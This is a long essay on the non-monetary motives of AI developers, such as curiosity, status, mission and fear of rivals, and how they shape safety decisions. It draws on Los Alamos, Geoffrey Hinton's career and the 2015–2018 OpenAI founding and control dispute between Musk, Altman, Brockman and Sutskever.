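# Non-monetary motives of AI developers and how they shape safety decisions

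## The motives and how they can be observed

In the spring of 2022, the American AI company Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude and kept it for safety research instead of selling access. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company began to release Claude about a year later, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk.

The people who build advanced AI earn a great deal, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions the "ever-growing pay packages" that employers use to compete for them. But they also want things a salary doesn't provide, such as the respect of their peers, a place in the history of science or the sense of doing something morally important. These non-monetary motives affect safety because the same people decide how long to test a model, whether to release it and when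 to stop training, and each motive can make them more or less careful.

### Terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, although *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) leaves Meta out of the leading group. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Caution means accepting delay, expense or lost standing to lower the risk of harm, for example by testing longer, withholding a model or pausing training. A developer who worries about a model but still releases it on schedule does not count as cautious.

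Curiosity is the wish to understand something or to see whether it can work. For example, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, recalled in his 2015 blog posts, *Machine Intelligence*, a university adviser who had become excited about the field again because brain research suggested that there might be only one algorithm left to find. Status is current standing among peers and the public, such as an engineer seeks when she wants her model at the top of this month's rankings. Legacy is the wish to be remembered for a lasting achievement. It can survive a long lack of status, as when a researcher puts up with twenty years of ridicule for the chance to solve a problem.

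Mission identity means seeing oneself and one's employer as the ones carrying out a moral task. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) wrote that his basic reason for leaving the grantmaking organisation for Anthropic in November 2025 was that the job might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. Loyalty is the wish to stand by colleagues. An employee who doubts a launch may keep quiet because an objection would sink her team's work. Fear of rivals is concern that a competitor will reach a powerful technology first and misuse it, handle it carelessly or take the credit. Altman expressed an early form of this fear in his posts when he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

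A motive is what someone wants, as distinct from a belief about what will happen. Two lab directors who want equally to avoid a catastrophe may still disagree about a pause, because one expects competitors to use the time to overtake them and the other expects competitors to pause too.

Fear of rivals is hard to judge because it combines a want, which may be public-spirited (a safe outcome) or selfish (the credit), with an expectation, which may be accurate or inflated. "If we don't, they will" can therefore be a sober forecast or an excuse for a decision already taken. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists "perceived competitive pressures" among the reasons why a developer might be less cautious. The word "perceived" matters because fear of a rival can shorten a testing schedule even when no rival is close. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026),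 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, described what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. A useful test is what the fearful person would do if the rival stopped. If they would slow down, they were acting on the forecast, but if they would look for a new rival, they probably wanted to go ahead anyway.

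### The less-careful-rival argument

People who build a technology they consider dangerous most often justify it by citing fear of rivals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

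1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whether or not we take part.
2. Those who build it first will have a large influence on how it turns out.
3. If we hold back, developers less careful than we are will take our place.
4. We will stay more careful than they are, even under the pressure of competition.
5. Our care removes more danger than our participation adds, for instance by speeding up the race.
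6. It is right to help build a dangerous thing if doing so lowers the total danger.

The conclusion is that we should build it. Only premise 6 is a moral claim. The other five are factual, though most are forecasts that nobody can check in advance.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the version of the argument that applies to states and shows that it depends heavily on the facts. If China is not planning to build AGI rapidly, the paper points out, other countries have no urgent need to race either. Losing also "loses much of its anticipated horror" if AI does not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Among companies, a lab that joins the race out of fear gives the others more reason to fear, so the premise that someone will build AGI anyway becomes more accurate as more people act on it.

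A lab that claims to be more careful than its competitors is the one worst placed to judge whether that is true. Every lab can believe it at the same time, but it must be false for the least careful one. The claim also has to remain true later, even when a competitor is only weeks behind. In its Charter, a statement of the company's principles, OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A lab that enters such a race in order to be the careful one faces the same shortage of time.

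Even sympathetic insiders are unsure whether participation adds more danger than it removes. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, partly because a frontier company can set an example in testing for danger, credibly share evidence of it and support regulation, but he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that outcome. Anthropic also has a reason for working at the frontier that would hold even if no rival were careless. It argues that some dangers may appear only in near-human-level systems and that some safety methods work only on large models.

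The moral premise is troubling because it compares a lab's risk with the risk that a rival would create, and so sets no upper limit on what the lab may do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how this reasoning could lead government officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Carlsmith joined an AI lab even though he holds that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

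### Evidence of motive

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so outsiders infer it from what developers say in public, what they write in private and what they give up.

Public statements are plentiful, but they are weak evidence of motives because speakers know they have an audience. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safe development to help a company attract the best staff and the most customers, which gives a lab a commercial reason to sound careful even if it isn't. Even frank statements are written with an audience in mind. Carlsmith showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it. He was speaking only for himself, and the post is hardly flattering to his new employer, but readers cannot know what he would have written in private.

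Emails, diaries and internal messages are franker, since their writers did not expect strangers to read them. But many of those that are now public came out through lawsuits, and litigants pick the passages that help their side. People also write such things in passing, when they are angry, tired or trying out a thought, so a line in the diary of Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, may record one evening's mood rather than a settled aim.

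Giving up money, position or standing is stronger evidence of a motive than words are, because someone insincere would have a reason not to do it. Coxon, for example, left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. But such sacrifices are rare, and the people who make them are unusual. They may have savings, other offers or firmer convictions than their colleagues, so their motives are a poor guide to the motives of those who stayed. A sacrifice also shows only that the person was sincere, not that the belief behind it is true.

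### Motivated reasoning

Developers can be sincere about safety and still misjudge it, because people also persuade themselves. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants. People who do this ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a welcome claim, but whether it requires them to believe an unwelcome one, and they don't notice that they have set two standards of proof. Evidence about AI safety is often ambiguous enough to allow a belief without requiring it. For example, an odd result in a safety evaluation may be a warning or a fault in the evaluation, and a team that has worked for a year towards a release would much prefer it to be a fault.

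A discussion beneath Carlsmith's post shows how hard it is for people to detect such influences in themselves. An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company wrote that their value had hardly ever come to mind when arguing internally for steps that would cost the company money. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the shares is weak evidence that they had no effect. The employee agreed, but described other pressures as far stronger: a stable and prestigious job, the surrounding social circle, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of belonging to a select group of insiders. If so, status and loyalty distort judgement in a lab more than shares do, and a rule against holding shares would remove only the smaller bias. This is one person's account, and people's accounts of their own motives are especially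 unreliable.

Anthropic similarly acknowledged in 2023, about its expectation of rapid progress, that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". Critics of the labs can be biased too, because someone whose friends all expect a disaster faces social pressure not to change her mind.

### The claim that the warnings are hype

Many outsiders doubt that the executives believe in the danger. In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, called their warnings "doom trolling". He imagined Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. Newport argued that companies that believe their own warnings should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't believe them are frightening millions of people for the benefit of shareholders.

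Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI published an alarming anecdote about GPT-4 in the model's system card, the document that describes a model's training and failures, but left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. No law required OpenAI to publish the card, and the article suggests that a frightening story is "the best advertising money can't buy". Other critics suspect that companies call their products dangerous as a form of lobbying, in the hope of getting rules that they can meet but smaller competitors cannot.

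The main reply is that many of these people held their views before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he thanked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, for reading drafts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has thought about AGI for more than two decades, and he told TIME that he used to raise its risks when many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Executives with as much to gain have also often taken the opposite view. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

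The dates don't rule out a commercial motive, since Altman helped found OpenAI later in the same year, and a belief he held sincerely in 2015 could still serve as a sales pitch in 2026. But it is hard to argue that nobody in the labs believes the warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, publicly confirmed that staff there "really do earnestly believe" in the danger. It is still plausible that the belief is both sincere and good for business. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that when the companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing.

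Newport's dilemma also leaves out developers who believe the warnings but think that stopping alone would make matters worse because less careful rivals would continue. Newport would no doubt answer that his imaginary Ford makes the same excuse. The disagreement would then be about whether those rivals exist and what they would do, rather than about the developers' sincerity.

### Why money cannot be subtracted

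At a growing lab, the non-monetary motives behind a decision cannot be isolated by subtracting the part that money explains, because equity, prestige and influence over the mission rise together. A successful release makes an engineer richer and more admired. If she believes that her employer is the responsible company, the release also, in her view, gives that company a larger say in how AI develops. She has all of these reasons to support the release, so her support does not show which of them mattered.

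Safety work can also be profitable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful to customers. Delaney and colleagues note that a wish to reduce large-scale risks was an important motive for founding OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. But they left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis because they could not tell how those values would affect research priorities and thought that profit might matter more as the stakes grew.

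For some staff, money is a means to the mission. An Anthropic employee reported in the discussion of Carlsmith's post that the company matches donations of equity three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their holding, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. Carlsmith counted donations among his reasons for accepting equity, alongside his family, his security and the freedom to fund his own projects. He also acknowledged the conflict of interest, because if safety ever required a lab to drop out of the race, the employees making that decision could lose a lot of money by dropping out.

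Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude in 2022 is ambiguous in the same way. The company gave up perhaps a year of sales, but it could later cite the delay to safety-minded recruits and customers as proof that it was more careful than other developers.

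## Scientific curiosity: the Los Alamos physicists and Geoffrey Hinton

AI researchers who explain why they build something dangerous often compare themselves with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Lab staff were still making the comparison in 2026. Many of those physicists joined because they feared a rival, Nazi Germany. Germany gave up before the bomb was finished, so what the physicists did next suggests what else kept them working.

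### Los Alamos after the German threat

From 1939 to 1942 the Americans mostly thought they were catching up with Germany, according to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment*. Germany gave nuclear research a lower priority after military setbacks in 1942, but the Americans went on fearing the German program for about two more years. They found good evidence of the change only in late 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg.

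Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, with a British team early in 1944. He described his departure in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the bomb project", which the Nuclear Museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. This shocked Rotblat, who had thought he was helping to prevent a Nazi victory. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier portraying him as a Soviet spy, then conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone his reasons for leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Jeremy Bernstein, who corresponded with him and wrote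 about him in The New York Review of Books in 2005, knew of no other scientist who did the same.

Germany had also been the main reason many of Rotblat's colleagues worked on the bomb, and he wondered why they stayed. The explanation he heard most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after they had tested it. Others meant to wait until the war was over, because a bomb that ended the fighting with Japan quickly might save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat described these groups as a minority with a social conscience. He wrote that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

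Rotblat is only one witness, and he had a stake in the account because he was explaining why he had acted differently from everyone else. He wrote forty years later and gave no numbers. The ban meant he had to rely on conversations from before he announced his decision or from long afterwards. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his own papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. The official pretext for his departure, worry about the wife he had left in Poland, may also have been partly true.

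Rotblat did not, however, claim to have acted on principle at once. In an interview in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he recalled realising soon after he arrived that his fear of a German bomb was groundless, because even the Americans, with all their resources, were still far from building one. Although he was the scientist most willing to leave, he kept working, unhappily, for most of the year because there was still a small chance that the Germans would find a shortcut.

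The war with Japan is the main alternative explanation for why the others stayed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, later testified that work sped up after Germany surrendered, so that the bomb would be available if needed. He added that "we wanted to have it done before the war was over". Scientists could have wanted this because they hoped to save lives or because they feared that peace would come before the test.

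### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer gave this testimony in April 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance (transcript in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). He was accused, among other things, of keeping people from working on the hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful than the atomic bomb. In October 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success, but its members objected, he testified, because they "did not like the weapon". Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

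By early 1951 physicists had found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer told the hearing that he could hardly imagine the committee writing in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it knew by 1951. In this context he said that if something is "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". The argument over its use, he added, comes only after the technical success. He said that the atomic bomb had gone the same way and that he didn't think anybody had opposed making it. (Rotblat had come to think the work pointless, but he had left under orders not to say so.) Oppenheimer recalled that the committee's later reports on the hydrogen bomb never returned to the moral and political issues.

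If a weapon is evil in any light, an elegant design does not make it less evil, so the testimony suggests that the design's appeal pushed the moral objection aside without answering it. But Oppenheimer also gave a strategic reason. He said a workable design would have convinced the committee that keeping the weapon from the Soviets was almost hopeless. In the meantime, President Truman had ordered the work to continue, so the committee was no longer advising on whether to start. Oppenheimer also had good reason to present his change of mind as technical, because he was accused of obstruction.

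Oppenheimer's description of the atomic bomb is more persuasive because it matches what Rotblat heard from colleagues. Rotblat had left the project and Oppenheimer had led it, so they had little reason to tell the same story.

### The Franck Report

Some scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did raise the question of the bomb's use before the test. The physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven there that included Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, June 1945) confirmed that fear of Germany had been the "main motivation" for the American effort. It argued that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for the use of their discoveries, because this one was much more dangerous than any before it.

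The committee proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. Other countries already knew the basic science, so secrecy would protect America for only a few years. After that, its safety would depend on international control, such as rationing uranium or tracking every pound mined, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. Even if agreement proved impossible, Franck and colleagues advised against early use because it would start the arms race sooner and leave America less time to increase its lead. They were cautious about using and revealing the bomb, but were willing to see the country build more.

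They were too late to have much influence. The committee advising the government had already concluded on June 1 that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Oppenheimer and three other physicists, reporting on June 16 as the Science Panel (1945), recommended telling the main allies about the weapon first, but accepted an obligation to use it to help save American lives. Oppenheimer recalled in 1954 that the panel had not thought scientists especially qualified to answer the question.

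The scientists who had decided to wait for the test had even less chance to affect the outcome, because the bomb fell on Hiroshima three weeks after the July 16 test.

Oppenheimer called Chicago the "hotbed" of the discussion and said he had heard very little talk of it at Los Alamos. The Chicago scientists had finished most of their part by then, while those at Los Alamos were still hurrying towards a test. This difference fits the idea that scientists working on an unsolved problem think less about how the result will be used, although long hours and strict secrecy could have had the same effect.

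### Hinton's account of himself

Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks, computer systems that learn from data, as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. Wright (2026), who interviewed him in 1983, remembers an "ebullient advocate for a maverick AI research program". Neural networks later became the basis of today's AI. In 2013, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton had founded with two students, as Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. But money or fame can hardly explain why he had spent the previous four decades on an unpopular idea.

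In 2015, after a conference at the Royal Society in London, Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet" (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015).

Hinton's answer is unusually good evidence of motive, because it was unflattering and he could have given a more respectable one. It was probably not spontaneous, though. He told Cade Metz of The New York Times in 2023 that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark whenever people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. In 2015 he also thought that full AI would arrive no sooner than 2070, so his answer shows how he weighed discovery against a danger he considered mostly distant.

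Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Metz implied that he left so that he could criticise the company, but Hinton publicly corrected this, as Popular Science reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He wanted to discuss the risks without having to consider how his words affected Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He was already wealthy and past the usual retirement age, so he had less to lose by leaving than most researchers would have.

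Hinton may have changed his mind without becoming any less curious. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. By 2023 he thought that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and he said that companies should not scale up their systems further "until they have understood whether they can control it". This reverses Oppenheimer's order, in which technical success came first and argument came afterwards.

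Hinton told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". This is a weaker claim than the less-careful-rival argument, because it does not suggest that the other person would have done more harm. It is also less convincing for Hinton than for most scientists, because few others were pursuing neural networks for much of his career and the breakthrough might have come years later without him.

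Hinton had once made some sacrifice over a moral objection. In the 1980s, when the Defense Department funded most American AI research, he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take the department's money. He continued the same research there, so his objection changed who paid for the work but did not stop it. Rotblat went further after the war by moving from nuclear weapons to medical physics.

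More recently, Hinton has extended his account to the whole field. "Researchers are interested in solving problems that have their curiosity," he told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). He said they have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise objects in images or generate convincing videos, and do not start from the future of humanity. He thought short-term profits drove the companies' owners. His description of researchers fits his own career well, but it is a much poorer fit for people such as Carlsmith, who joined a lab because of what AI might do to humanity.

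### How curiosity postpones the question of use

Curiosity affects safety mainly through what people choose to work on next. A researcher with a well-defined technical problem may get a result this week, and she will know when she has solved it. If she asks what people will do with her work, she can't test her answer, may have no special expertise in the question, and expects someone else to make the decision. She can keep putting the question off without ever concluding that it is unimportant.

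Researchers who put off asking how a technology will be used also have no obvious moment to return to the question. Before the technology works, worrying about its use seems premature, because it may never work. Once it works, the people who want to use it have plans, and rivals know that it is possible. By then the researcher may have a new problem to solve. When Oppenheimer returned from the first test of the atomic bomb, he found on his desk the decisive measurements of tritium, a form of hydrogen, for the hydrogen bomb.

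People can satisfy their curiosity about a technology by building and testing it, without putting it to use. A physicist who wanted to know whether the calculations were right had the answer after the test in New Mexico, before the attack on Hiroshima. An AI researcher who wants to know what a larger model can do has to train and test it but doesn't have to release it. Curiosity is therefore more likely to weaken caution when a lab decides whether to build a model than when it decides whether to release one.

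### Curiosity in favour of caution

Some of the most interesting open problems in AI are about safety. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman quotes Hinton as saying that "the research question" is how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control, and that nobody knows the answer. A scientist who likes hard problems could find this one as attractive as making the systems more capable.

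People who study catastrophes seem to enjoy the work. The New Yorker describes Bostrom setting out a problem about human extinction on a whiteboard "with visible pleasure", and his colleague Toby Ord recalled how Bostrom would drop by at the end of the day with a puzzle and leave him to ponder it overnight. But they are philosophers and had no product release to delay. Curious researchers at an AI lab may want more time to study a model before the company sells it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has expressed a similar preference for science over products.

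A safety researcher can still choose an elegant problem over an urgent one. Curiosity about safety favours caution most clearly when the question is about an existing model and the lab is willing to delay the release until it has an answer. If the question can only be answered by studying a larger model, as Anthropic believes is sometimes the case, the same curiosity pushes the lab to train one.

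### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

The Manhattan Project was a wartime government programme, so physicists who left decisions about the bomb's use to others were deferring to a government with the authority to make them. AI companies usually decide for themselves when to release a model, so their researchers have less reason to think the decision belongs to somebody else. The physicists also had a stronger case for haste, because people were dying in the war every day. They had no financial stake in the bomb, which makes Los Alamos a clearer example of curiosity as a motive than a company whose researchers profit when their experiments succeed.

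Secrecy makes the physicists' behaviour harder to interpret. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider their own position. It is hard to know how many would have followed him if he had been free to speak, as Hinton was in 2023. Hinton told Metz that, unlike with nuclear weapons, there is no way of knowing whether companies or countries are working on AI in secret. An AI lab that fears a rival may therefore never get the kind of evidence that Alsos found in Strasbourg.

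The atomic bomb project also had a clear end point, because the bomb would either explode or fail. Groves was even unsure whether his orders allowed work on the hydrogen bomb. AI has no equivalent of the test in New Mexico, since developers use each model to help build the next one and disagree about what would count as finishing. A researcher who wants to wait for technical success before discussing the consequences can wait indefinitely. But AI developers have to make a new decision with every model, so they have many more chances to stop than the physicists did.

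## Fear of a rival: the founding of OpenAI and the 2017 dispute over control

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, to suggest "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world, while the researchers earned what they might at a start-up. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to the court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

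Altman wrote that someone would build AI regardless, but he did not explain why Google would do it worse, which the argument about a less careful rival also requires. He may have thought Google careless, objected to any one company having so much power, or simply wanted to win. He was more specific in June, when he told Musk that the project should build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because spreading the power widely seemed safest.

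Altman also proposed that the researchers' financial gains not depend on what they built, to reduce their conflict of interest. An email published by OpenAI (2024) shows that by November he was planning bylaws that required the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Someone who only wanted to beat Google would not have needed these precautions, although Altman was writing to a potential donor who was known to worry about AI.

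Money does not explain why the first researchers joined. OpenAI offered them $175,000 a year. The day after its launch in December 2015, it added $100,000 because it expected large counteroffers from DeepMind, Google's London AI lab. Facebook had verbally offered one of the researchers about $1.25 million a year. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and co-founder, left Google and, in Brockman's view, gave up millions. Altman told Musk that the staff were not worried about DeepMind's offers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Status probably also helped. One recruit called Musk's involvement "awesome" in an email that appears in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*.

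### Musk's view of Hassabis

Musk traces his fear of Google to arguments with its co-founder Larry Page. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital minds. Musk gave this account of a private quarrel to a jury more than ten years later, in a case he wanted to win, so his emails from early 2016 are better evidence. They are mostly about DeepMind.

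On February 19, 2016, Musk told his co-founders that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. When Brockman asked him two days later how much to offer new recruits, Musk told him to pay whatever it took. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

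The phrase "AGI dictatorship" came later, in a September 2017 email to Musk from Sutskever and Brockman. They wrote that he was concerned that Demis Hassabis could create one, and that they were too. But in the emails made public, nobody mentions anything Hassabis had said or done to suggest that he wanted such power. Hassabis and his colleagues were trying to get Google to agree to independent oversight of their work.

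Musk's fear was also hard to correct because he thought it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", as he wrote in the February 19 email. This is often sensible in business, where a company that makes this mistake may only work harder than it needed to. But when the product is dangerous, the same mistake can lead a lab to hurry and take risks for no reason. Sutskever answered that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, which was a reason to be less alarmed. By the following summer, however, he had a new reason to hurry.

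### The need for computing power

In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota and needed far more computing power than its researchers had expected. In July Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, already had about 100,000. He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion, but OpenAI could not expect donors to give nearly that much.

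Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras. He had helped found OpenAI so that no single company would dominate AI, but he was now looking for a way to get far ahead of everyone else. He presented this as part of "building safe AGI", but the four requirements he listed were the best results each year, more chips, more staff and the hardware advantage, and did not include safety research.

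Musk told Brockman on July 13 that a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. Eight days later he forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's technology, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". He was already leaning towards a for-profit, so fear of China can't have been his original reason. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit in 2018 and then, at some unknown date, a government project.

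### The dispute over control

On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and the founders began negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. According to Local News Matters, Brockman later testified that he and Sutskever had proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each for themselves.

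Control was harder to settle than shares. In late August Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever would not negotiate on their condition that no single person should ever have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying". On September 13 he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, including four he would appoint, and thought that if everyone else on it opposed him, "we should probably lose".

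This fell short of a demand for permanent control, but Altman testified in 2026 that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman also said that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk suggested he might pass it to his children. Altman had a stake in the case as a defendant, but the worry about Musk's control also appears in Zilis's notes from August 2017, long before the lawsuit.

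Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On September 20, the day after they had considered a final commitment, they emailed Musk and Altman to say they had made a mistake. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", they wrote. Musk had told them he didn't want this, but he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They argued that if the group was trying to prevent a dictatorship under Hassabis, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

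They then told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals.

They also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, which was why they had not pushed harder on control. They had kept quiet because they were afraid of damaging the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners. The email is some of the best evidence of motive in the case, because it embarrassed the two men who wrote it and put most of their funding at risk. It also shows how a concern about safety can go unspoken. Both men thought that nobody should control AGI alone, but money and loyalty nearly led them to sign a deal that might have allowed it. They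 stood to gain some power if Musk had less, though they offered to give up equity and personal control to keep working with him.

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He would stop funding OpenAI until Sutskever and Brockman made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, without answering the question about his motives. Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and had found their messages "childish at times".

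Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, but the team did not want to work there. On January 31, 2018, he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left on February 20, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

Ambition could explain why Musk wanted control, and OpenAI points out that he also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Fear of rivals could also explain it. Someone who believes that AGI will give its controller enormous power, and who distrusts the people likely to control it, may sincerely conclude that he should be in charge. Sutskever and Brockman's objection applies whether or not Musk was sincere, because a structure that depends on one person's good intentions fails if those intentions change.

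### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept a diary throughout the dispute, and Musk's lawyers obtained it for the lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024. The line they used most was "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters dates it to August 2017. If so, Brockman was hoping to get rich from a for-profit that Musk was also planning. But *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) places it just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would make it more damaging. Zilis passed on that assurance on September 22, so the two dates are hard to reconcile.

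Brockman said in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive that "definitely mattered". According to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, he testified at the trial that his financial interests still came second to the mission. By then his shares, for which he had paid nothing, were worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given back $29 billion of that, and Brockman conceded that he had not. His modest early salary supports his account of his motives in 2015, but he has made no comparable sacrifice since the shares became valuable.

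Brockman's entries about Musk and the nonprofit are from November 6, 2017, when Musk was still on the board. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman as writing that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". They also quoted his prediction that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". They argued that Brockman was knowingly planning a betrayal.

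OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts and gives them the opposite interpretation. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, and Brockman wrote that they could not, because if they then set up a for-profit within three months, "it was a lie". On this reading, he was refusing to make a promise he might break. He also wrote that Sutskever felt they should not force Musk out and should try to make the nonprofit work. *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

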